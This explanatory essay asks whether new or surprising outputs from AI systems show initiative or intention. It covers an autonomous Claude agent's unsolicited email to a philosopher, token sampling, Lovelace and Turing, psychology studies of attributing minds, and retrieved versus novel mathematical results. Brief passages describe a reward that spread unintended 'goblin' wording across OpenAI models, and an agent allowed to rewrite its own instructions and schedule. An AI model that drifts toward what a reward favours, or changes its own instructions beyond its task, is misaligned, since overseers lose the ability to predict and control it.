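# Whether novelty in AI outputs implies initiative or intention

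## The inference from novelty, and how a model produces an output

AI systems that generate text, images, computer code or mathematical proofs often produce things that nobody expected, including their builders. When an output is new or unexpected, observers frequently conclude that the system took the initiative or intended something by it. This step is the inference from novelty. The dispute is older than current AI systems, since Ada Lovelace in 1843 and Alan Turing in 1950 differed over whether a machine could do anything new. Whether the inference is sound affects who deserves credit for an invention made with AI, and who is responsible for the harm when an AI system does something unforeseen.

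Novelty is easy to confuse with surprise. An output is novel if it has not occurred before in some stated body of earlier things, such as one person's experience, a model's training data or all of history. It is surprising if it differs from what a particular observer expected. A random string of forty letters has almost certainly never occurred before but surprises no one, while an old proverb can surprise someone who has never heard it.

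### An email and four premises

In late February 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". It discussed a paper he had recently published and identified its sender as Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, running as an autonomous agent. The stated reason for writing was that "your work addresses questions I actually face". According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, the person behind the agent, Stanford physics and computer science student Alexander Yue, did not come forward for most of a month. Yue had written a 306-line program that gave the model a memory, web access and a limited budget, and had told it to decide for itself "what it wants to do". By his account, the agent noted its limited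 resources, turned to philosophy papers, and eventually emailed Shevlin and two other researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers to talk about their consciousness* set this email beside two similar ones, to the AI researcher Cameron Berg and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, as evidence that agents are "taking matters into their own hands". Yue spoke in the same vein when he told Fast Company that the agent was "so interested in this paper", though in the same interview he warned against personifying agents too much. Written out, the reasoning runs:

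1. The output was not expected.
2. Nobody asked for it in particular.
3. So it came from the system itself.
4. So the system started it or meant it.

An output is unexpected relative to an observer's expectations, and the next section discusses what that can reveal about a machine. The claims that nobody asked for the output and that it came from the system itself depend on where unexpected outputs come from and whether a random draw can be a choice. Each of those questions then has its own section. The argument's last line joins two conclusions that need different evidence: that the system started something, and that it meant something. The report tests the first against cases of agents that seemed to act unprompted, and the second against theories of intention and then experiments on the insides of models.

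People disputed several of these lines as soon as Shevlin posted the email. Before Yue came forward, Landymore pointed out in *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* that a human might simply have prompted an agent to write it, in which case somebody had asked for it. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubted that the content came from the system itself. Shevlin had posted that such an email would have seemed like science fiction a couple of years earlier, and Birch replied that in a way it still was, since chatbots can now write science fiction fluently. Shevlin explained that he had meant receiving a thoughtful email from an autonomous agent, not necessarily AI consciousness. Birch countered that Claude had in effect been told to adopt the persona of a humble, curious assistant unsure of its own consciousness, and that it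 could just as well adopt a dramatically different one. Settling such disagreements requires some knowledge of how the email's text was produced.

### Training on text, then by reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Together, these probabilities are called the probability distribution over next tokens.

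The parameters start out roughly random, and training adjusts them. In the first phase, the training program feeds the model a stretch of text, mostly written by people, and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token, so the penalty is 0.69 if *p* was 0.5 and 2.30 if *p* was 0.1. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Keshet (2026) explains in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that during this phase the model always continues from the real text and never from its own guesses, which engineers call teacher forcing. The result is a function that approximates how tokens follow one another in writing.

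Keshet adds that sampling, the random drawing of tokens, plays no part in training. That is true of the phase just described, but developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers by sampling. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The score may come from human ratings, a second model that imitates such ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

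Rewards can have effects their designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such effect in the models behind ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. An optional playful style, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained this style with a separate reward. In 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, the reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. It applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from one setting to another, which can grow stronger when model-written answers containing these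 words are reused in later training. OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered the training data, but training of GPT-5.5 had already begun.

### From scores to words

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the model can generate text. Lecture slides from Stanford University divide this process into two steps, computing the probability of each possible next token from the text so far and then sampling from that distribution. The program adds the sampled token to the text and repeats both steps, so each token is used in computing the probabilities of later ones. One unlikely word early in an answer can therefore change everything that follows.

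The probabilities come from raw scores. For each token *i* the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, a positive number set by whoever runs the model. Dividing the scores by a larger *T* shrinks the differences between them, which makes the probabilities more even. A smaller *T* has the opposite effect.

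Suppose the text is "She opened the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "door" with a score of 4, "letter" with 2 and "volcano" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the token's probability. At temperature 2, the scores are halved to 2, 1 and 0, and the exponentials become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a total of 11.11.

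| Token | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | at *T* = 1 | at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 4 | 0.982 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| letter | 2 | 0.018 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| volcano | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

"Volcano" therefore appears about once in 3,000 draws at temperature 0.5, once in 63 at temperature 1, and once in 11 at temperature 2. Temperature changes only the conversion from scores to probabilities, so the scores and the order of the candidates are the same in all three columns.

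Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) note in *Text Generation* that sharply peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. Operators therefore often combine temperature with a cut-off. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 2 and temperature 1, the probability of "door" rises to 0.881 and that of "letter" to 0.119, while "volcano" is excluded. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, that set is "door" and "letter" at both temperature 1 and temperature 2, so "volcano" is excluded at both.

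### Seeds, and temperature 0

A computer normally makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. One common method lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, then takes a number in that range from the generator. At temperature 1, "door" covers 0 to 0.867, "letter" covers 0.867 to 0.984, and "volcano" covers the rest. If the generator produces 0.95, the next word is "letter". At temperature 2, the boundaries move to 0.665 and 0.910, so the same 0.95 produces "volcano".

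Reusing the same seed, prompt and settings should produce exactly the same text, provided that the scores are also the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that runs models and accepts a seed with each request, so that even high-temperature outputs are repeatable.

At temperature 0, software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead of drawing one at random, so the seed makes no difference. The softmax formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software follows the formula's behaviour as *T* approaches 0. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the power (*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)/*T*. "Door" is about 7 times as probable as "letter" at temperature 1, about 55 times at 0.5 and about 485 million times at 0.1. As *T* approaches 0, the ratio grows without limit and the probability of the top token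 approaches 1.

Model outputs on shared servers still vary at temperature 0, for a reason unrelated to sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split between two versions of Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City".

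The cause was rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the sum is rounded. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. On a shared server, the order of such additions depends on how many other requests the machine is handling, so the scores shift very slightly with the load, enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 completions were identical. The fix slows the model, by about 34 percent on average in the version that LMSYS built.

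### From a model to an agent

A bare model does nothing between requests. It also keeps no record of earlier conversations, beyond what some program puts into the text that it receives. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop, with tools, a memory and standing instructions:

1. A trigger, such as a user's message or a clock, starts the program.
2. The program assembles a text from the standing instructions, the notes in memory and any new information.
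3. The model continues that text, token by token.
4. If the continuation contains a command in an agreed format, for example to search the web or send an email, the program carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
5. The program returns to step 3 until the model produces a signal that it has finished, or until time or money runs out.

Standing instructions can be narrow or very wide. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Yue's instruction to decide "what it wants to do" left the aim open.

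The public record of Yue's agent, under the name Aris, shows the same loop. A scheduled job starts the program, which loads memory files from earlier sessions. The agent works and saves its notes, and computation stops until the next start. In *AGI_fork*, an earlier copy of the Aris record, a log lists four sessions between the evening of 26 February 2026 and the next morning, four to five hours apart. In the first, the agent built a tool for reading email, read about a theory of consciousness, failed three times to get past a LinkedIn bot check, and emailed Yue for help. According to the record, Yue had also given the agent the ability to change its own instructions and schedule. The model generated these descriptions, so they are weaker evidence than an independent log. On the main points, however, they agree with what Yue told Fast Company.

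The agent's email had many sources. The model supplied probabilities for the words, and a sampling procedure picked among them. A program carried out the command to send, a clock had started the session, and the memory files held notes on the questions that Shevlin's paper discusses. Yue's instructions underlay all of this. Anyone who says the email came from "the system itself" has to decide which of these sources belong to the system.

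The claim that the system meant its email is a claim about intention. An intention is a state that represents an aim, guides behaviour towards it and explains why the behaviour occurred, although theories differ on what such a state requires. Intentionality is a much broader term that philosophers use for being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the two, since beliefs, hopes and hatred all have intentionality but are not intentions.

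## Surprise and what it does to the observer

### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

The Analytical Engine was a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but never completed. Punched cards would have controlled which operations it carried out and on which numbers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of a French article about the engine, with long notes of her own. In one note she warned against exaggerating its powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

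Lovelace's remark does not mention surprise, and her notes are compatible with it. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, provided that someone knew the series of operations. She also imagined people inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them, which would give results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little practical use from this. Such results would be new and perhaps unexpected, but people would have supplied every operation that led to them.

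### Turing's first answer

More than a century later, Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He considered the version that a machine can "never do anything really new", and replied that people may be no better off, because nobody can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from what they were taught or follow from well-known general principles. He thought a better version was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer it directly. Machines surprised him very often, he wrote, largely because he did not calculate carefully enough what they would do. He would assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget that this was an assumption, and be surprised by the result.

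Turing expected a critic to reply that such surprises come from Turing's own creative mental act and reflect no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine. That seems right, but if a book can surprise a reader just as its author can, then the reader's surprise does not distinguish things that originate ideas from things that merely carry them.

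Turing traced the objection to a fallacy, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what it will produce. Turing gave an example while answering a different objection in the same paper. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The program followed his instructions exactly and initiated nothing, yet its behaviour would have baffled any outside observer.

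Turing went further in a BBC broadcast the following year, saying that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". This is close to the inference from novelty, but it also requires the output to be interesting.

### Delacroix's criticism

Sylvie Delacroix of King's College London thinks that Turing changed the subject from originality to surprise. She argues that trying to originate something is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprising someone. A rainbow can surprise a walker although it isn't trying to originate anything. A friend's original theorem may not surprise people who know how talented the friend is. A mother often cannot predict what her toddler will do next, but she doesn't call the toddler original for that reason.

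Delacroix (2017), in *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, calls the surprises in Turing's reply trivial, because everyone expects calculations to fail now and then. She contrasts these with surprises that make people reconsider how they understand themselves or their surroundings. She also distinguishes surprises that depend entirely on the observer's interpretation from "co-produced" ones, which someone's effort to originate something helped to bring about.

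A surprise can be important without being co-produced. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, made a move that no expert had anticipated, and this led experts to revise some of their assumptions about strategy. On Delacroix's account, the surprise mattered, but the experts originated what was new. The program had picked one of the legal moves, and the experts needed their knowledge of the game to see which assumptions the move had upset.

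Her counterexamples are enough to show that surprise is distinct from originality. Her further claim, that the machines of 2017 lacked any capacity to originate, depends on a more demanding theory, in which originating something means interpreting people's shared expectations and challenging them while remaining intelligible. Someone who judges originality by results alone, as Turing did in his broadcast, will reject this requirement. He could add that anyone who won't assume in advance that a machine is an agent has little besides its outputs to judge by. But that would at most explain why people rely on surprise, without showing that it is reliable.

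### Turing's second answer

Turing gave a better reply to Lovelace at the end of the 1950 paper. He proposed that engineers build a simple "child machine" and teach it, partly through reward and punishment signals, rather than try to program an adult mind directly. A reward would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment would make them less likely. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

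Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of its behaviour. Someone using a computer for ordinary calculation, by contrast, aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given the teacher's ignorance, Turing found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

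The limit that Lovelace placed on the Analytical Engine does not apply to trained models. The engine needed someone who knew the series of operations, but nobody knows the series of operations by which a language model produces a paragraph, because the training program found the parameters. When OpenAI rewarded a playful style and mentions of goblins spread into other answers, its staff had to work out afterwards how that had happened.

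A teacher's ignorance is a fact about the teacher, so it still leaves open whether the machines originate anything. Turing approached the question differently, writing that an idea put into an ordinary machine produces a response and then dies away, like the sound of a piano string struck by a hammer. In some human minds, one idea sets off a whole theory made up of further ideas, as a single neutron can set off a growing chain reaction in a large enough atomic pile. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. He did not claim that the comparison proved anything, and described it as a recitation "tending to produce belief". But it shifts attention from the observer's surprise to what the machine does after a prompt.

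### Surprise in bits

Information theory has a measure of how unexpected an event is, called surprisal. If an observer gives an event *x* the probability *p*(*x*), its surprisal for that observer is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2, such as heads on a fair coin, carries 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. An event the observer was certain of carries 0 bits.

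The probability always depends on who or what is making the prediction. In the earlier example of a three-word vocabulary, the model gave "volcano" a probability of 1 in 63, so for the model the word carries about 6 bits of information. For a reader who expected it once in 1,000 times, it carries about 10. For an engineer who has the model, the settings and the seed, it carries none, because she can compute the draw in advance. The model and the word are the same in all three cases, so a reader's astonishment is evidence of the gap between the reader's expectations and the model's probabilities, and only indirectly evidence about the model.

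Surprisal also grows with length, because the surprisals of successive tokens add up. Suppose an email is 200 tokens long and each token had a probability of 1/2 given the ones before it. The exact text then carries 200 bits of surprisal, a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Nearly any email of that length is extremely improbable in this sense, even a dull one, so failing to predict an agent's exact words is no sign that anything unusual happened.

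People's feeling of surprise depends on a coarser description of events than the exact outcome. Forty letters drawn at random carry 188 bits whatever they are, but an observer sees only "a jumble of letters", which is what she expected. If the letters spelled her address, she would be amazed, although that string was no less probable than any other. Bayesian surprise, a second measure, comes closer to this reaction by measuring how much an event changes the observer's beliefs. Each frame of static on a television screen has a very high surprisal, but it changes nobody's beliefs about the television. Bayesian surprise therefore partly resembles Delacroix's non-trivial surprise, though it too depends on what the observer believed beforehand. The email from Yue's agent surprised Shevlin, who knew nothing of the program, more than it could have surprised someone who had read its instructions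 and memory files.

The training penalty described earlier, −ln *p*, is surprisal calculated with natural logarithms. In this narrow sense, computers already register surprise at each token people write. Delacroix suggests reversing Turing's question to ask whether we can surprise computers, but she means non-trivial surprise, which she holds would take a degree of interpretive sophistication that digital machinery did not have when she wrote.

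### Unpredictable machines seem to have minds

Surprise also affects what people believe about the thing that surprised them. The psychology paper *On seeing human* (2007) proposes that people attribute human characteristics to other things partly out of "effectance motivation", the desire to explain and understand how those things behave. People know a great deal about human minds, so they can readily make sense of a puzzling object by treating it as if it had one. If this is right, unpredictable objects should seem more human than predictable ones.

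Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested this in six studies. They began by asking 49 students how often their computer malfunctioned and how far it appeared to "have a mind of its own". The two ratings had a correlation of .52. Among 63 other students, malfunctions correlated more weakly, at .34, with the impression that the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires. These correlations don't establish that unexpected behavior caused the impressions, because a malfunction is annoying as well as unexpected, and people who know little about computers may both have more problems and understand them less.

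The next four studies were experiments. The table gives the average ratings of mind, on scales where 1 means "not at all".

| Study | People | Comparison | Scale | Average rating of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | Gadgets described as unpredictable or predictable | 1–7 | 2.02 and 1.69 |
| 3 | 23 | The same comparison in a brain scanner | 1–5 | 2.73 and 1.58 |
| 4 | 55 | Robot answering "yes" 50%, 80% or 20% of the time | 1–5 | 1.87, 1.57 and 1.26 |
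| 5 | 63 | Paid to predict a robot, or only watching it | 1–7 | 2.20 and 1.65 |

In Study 2, each participant read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some participants read that the owner could program whether Clocky ran away or jumped on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other. Participants rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally. The unpredictable versions scored higher on these items but lower on attractiveness and efficiency, so participants were not simply rating them higher on everything.

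However, both averages are close to the bottom of the scale. Most participants evidently did not believe that an alarm clock had intentions, and unpredictability changed the average by only a third of a point. The descriptions also varied control along with predictability, since a gadget the owner cannot program is harder both to control and to predict. Control may have a separate effect. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, people who could not control moving marbles described them in more intentional terms than people who could.

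Waytz and colleagues asked 39 people whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable. They were checking whether people simply think of humans as unpredictable, so that the word "unpredictable" brings humans to mind.

The brain scans were meant to test whether people were thinking of minds or only using a figure of speech. When participants rated unpredictable gadgets, activity was higher in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active when people think about others' minds. The same region also helps process rewards and prediction errors, so its activity alone is weak evidence that participants were thinking of minds. Its activity also rose and fell with that of other regions linked to thinking about minds, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. Four of the 23 participants gave every gadget the lowest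 possible rating.

Study 4 is the closest to a conversation with a chatbot. Visitors to a Chicago science museum typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. A program ignored the questions and answered at random, with fixed proportions of "yes" and "no". Visitors attributed more mind to the robot when the two answers were equally common than when one dominated, although the difference from the mostly-yes version was too small to be statistically reliable. An even split has an average surprisal of 1 bit per answer, compared with about 0.72 bits for an 80–20 split. Visitors thus saw more mind behind less predictable answers, even though the answers were random in every version.

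In Study 5, participants watched videos of a robot that were cut off before each action ended. Some had to predict the ending, earning a dollar for each correct answer, and they attributed more mind to the robot than the others did. Because everyone saw the same videos, this difference must have come from the observers. In the last study, 42 people described a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, treating two of them as human-like and two objectively. They felt slightly better able to understand and predict the two they had treated as human-like. The researchers did not test whether predictions actually improved, so the experiment shows only that seeing a mind in an object makes it feel more understandable.

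People make a similar judgement about themselves. *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will* (Ebert and Wegner, 2011) found that participants asked to act in a random sequence experienced their behaviour as freer. These experiments explain why people so easily infer initiative or intention from novelty, but they also weaken that inference. When an unexpected output seems to an observer to have come from a mind, it would often have seemed that way even if a random number generator had produced it.

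One likely reason is that an intention is easier to think of than a mechanism. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* suggests this may be why children still favour agents as causes after learning that batteries and wires can make objects behave in complicated ways. The difference in effort is very large for language models. When a model at temperature 0 changed its account of Feynman's birthplace, anyone could say at once that it had changed its mind, but to explain the change, engineers had to discover that the load on a server alters the order of additions.

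People may also have evolved to see agents where there are none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory that humans detect agents too readily because overlooking one was more dangerous. Someone who mistakes a wind-blown bush for a predator loses little, while someone who overlooks a real predator may die. Such a bias would be a poor basis for deciding whether a program meant what it wrote. The paper adds that fluent language prompts people to see a mind even when they know they are dealing with a computer, an effect it calls "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. None of the gadgets in the 2010 experiments could hold a conversation, so those results may understate the effect of a surprising chatbot.

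### Infants look for order

In three experiments reported in *Early understandings of the link between agents and order*, Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) found that 12-month-olds link order with agents and disorder with inanimate objects. This expectation appears to last into the preschool years. If infants relied on unpredictability to recognise agents, they should have linked disorder with agents at least as strongly as order.

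Movement can suggest an agent to infants too. Beier and Carey (2013), reviewing earlier experiments, note that 12-month-olds treat even geometric figures with no face or body as agents if the figures repeatedly approach the same end point by different paths, or move efficiently given the obstacles around them.

Even infants are more likely to see an object as an agent if it causes harm. In the experiments of *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, six-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as an agent after watching it interfere with what another agent was trying to do, but not after watching it help or make the same movements with no good or bad result. This complicates the study of malfunctioning computers, since students may have seen minds in them partly out of annoyance. It also suggests that people will be quicker to see intention in an AI system's harmful surprises than in its pleasant ones,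 even when the same process produces both.

The cues of order and unpredictability can occur together. A figure that reaches the same end point by various paths has a predictable destination, even though its movements are hard to predict. Turing similarly describes intelligence as a slight departure from completely disciplined behaviour that does not become random. People often behave this way. A friend on her way to work may take any of several streets, but she will probably arrive at the office.

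Language models also produce text that is both unpredictable and orderly, for reasons that need not involve an aim. Sampling varies the wording from one answer to the next, and training keeps the answers grammatical and relevant. If both cues affect adults, a model should seem most like it has a mind at some middle temperature, since a very low setting makes its text repetitive and a very high one makes it incoherent. An operator could then make a model seem more or less like an agent by changing the temperature.

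Observers would do better to look for a goal that stays the same while the methods change. The log of Yue's agent contains a small example: after repeatedly failing LinkedIn's bot check, the agent emailed Yue for help. If the log is accurate, that change of method is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the email to Shevlin, which attracted far more attention because nobody had expected it. The change of method does not show where the goal came from.

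## Where unexpected outputs come from

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two senses of novelty. An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to the mind that had it, and historically novel if, as far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. *Creativity in a nutshell* gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, without ever having read *Macbeth*. Shakespeare had the idea first, but she still had to think of it. *Creativity and artificial intelligence* extends psychological novelty to AI systems and treats it as the more fundamental notion.

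A language model's closest equivalent to a mind's past experience is its training data and any text it has received since. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check whether an output is new in this sense. Most observers can only compare an output with what they already know, so they can mistake an old result for a discovery.

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity searches an existing style or set of rules for untried possibilities, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, allowing ideas that were previously impossible. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Boden thinks AI can model all three.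 However, her categories describe the ideas, and surprising outputs of the same kind may have quite different causes.

### Retrieval

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder reported that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

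The solutions were new to Bloom and to OpenAI's staff, but they already existed, and GPT-5 found them because it was asked to look. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke ran the searches. They gave the model a link to each problem, or a screenshot, and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the website listed the problem as open.

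GPT-5 supplied references for the answers it found, and finding them took some skill, so Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, is too harsh in writing that the model scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. One solution appeared in a 1961 paper as a brief aside between two theorems, and a published review of the paper had missed it. In another case the model added a step. Erdős had asked for a graph, a network of points and lines, in which every set of *m* points contains nearly *m*/2 points with no lines between them. The paper GPT-5 found showed something slightly different, that nearly all of the *m* points can be split into two groups with no lines inside either group. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger group must contain nearly *m*/2 points, which is what Erdős wanted.

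Retrieval is harder to recognise when no search takes place. The same report describes how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it gave an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier. The report concludes that GPT-5 apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. But the faulty attempts are at least as consistent with GPT-5 working the proof out again from a classical theorem. Although the proof was not historically novel, nobody can tell whether it was psychologically novel without the training data and a way to trace its influence.

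Amateurs made similar mistakes. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). Another problem turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese team-selection test (Liu, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

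*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about 60 AI contributions to Erdős problems that involved little human help and have no known comparable literature. For about 25 others, people found comparable literature only afterwards. So nearly three in ten of the results that first looked original had a precedent, and further searching could raise that share.

Retrieval cannot account for everything, though. By early January 2026 Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another Erdős problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so the model could have retrieved a disproof only if someone had written one down without anyone noticing. The model used algebraic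 number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had worked on the proof with Claude and released it in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

Even such results may have precedents that were never published. Liu reports that when OpenAI released ten results from its model Astra in August 2026, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

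### Recombination

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture combined existing fields in a new way, so it is at least combinational in Boden's sense. Nobody can yet explain step by step how the model arrived at that combination. For small image generators, *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) gives an explanation precise enough to predict individual pictures.

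A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, a program gradually fades real images and adds random noise until only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse this by estimating how each pixel should change at each noise level. To generate an image, the program starts from fresh noise and applies the network's corrections step by step. In the version that Kamb and Ganguli mainly study, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same noise always produces the same image.

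For a finite set of training images, the best possible correction has an exact formula. Let *x* be the current noisy image, *y* a training image, and *a* the strength of the remaining signal, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. The direction in which the image should move, known as the score, is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1-a}\sum_{y}\left(\sqrt{a}\,y - x\right)W(y \mid x)$$

Here *W*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the noisy image *x* came from the training image *y*. Each training image pulls *x* towards a faded copy of that training image, and the pull is stronger when *W*(*y* | *x*) is higher.

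This pull reinforces itself. Suppose the training set contains two single-pixel images, one black (−1) and one white (1). When *a* is 0.5, a noisy pixel with a value of 0.2 has a 64 percent chance of having started out white, so it moves towards white. If it has reached 0.5 by the time *a* is 0.8, the chance is 99 percent. The same happens with full-sized images, so a diffusion model that achieved its training objective perfectly could only produce images that were each an exact copy of one training image.

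Many image generators use convolutional networks, which cannot compute the ideal correction to each pixel because they are restricted by locality and equivariance. Locality means that the network's correction to a pixel depends only on the patch of the image around it. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same rule everywhere. A patch in the middle of the image therefore contains no information about its position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best corrections possible under each restriction.

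| Restriction | What the process can produce |
|---|---|
| None | Exact copies of training images |
| Equivariance only | Copies of training images, shifted |
| Locality only | Mosaics of patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position in any training image |

Locality matters most, because distant patches can now match different training images. Kamb and Ganguli give the example of a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, with patches of three by three pixels. The process can then produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, although neither training image has stripes. A single black pixel on a white background breaks it. The number of permitted pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

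Kamb and Ganguli then gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They used four standard collections of small images, including handwritten digits and faces. The median *r*², where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted type of network on each collection, and ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across all the networks. The only thing the formula needed from the trained networks was the patch size, which shrinks as an image takes shape.

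The formula also predicted the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches are only about five pixels wide, so corrections in one part of the picture do not depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere. The same mechanism produces striking new designs, although a viewer might take those as a sign of imagination and a third trouser leg as a malfunction.

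Larger image generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. Kamb and Ganguli's unchanged formula still predicted the output of one such model with a median *r*² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only reproduces training images. The model often seemed to turn the patch mosaic into a recognisable object. Finn, Keller and colleagues tested the effect of attention in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (2025), using tiny images whose colours had to follow the same pairing rule throughout. The rule was followed in 64.03 percent of images generated with attention and 10.88 percent of those generated without it.

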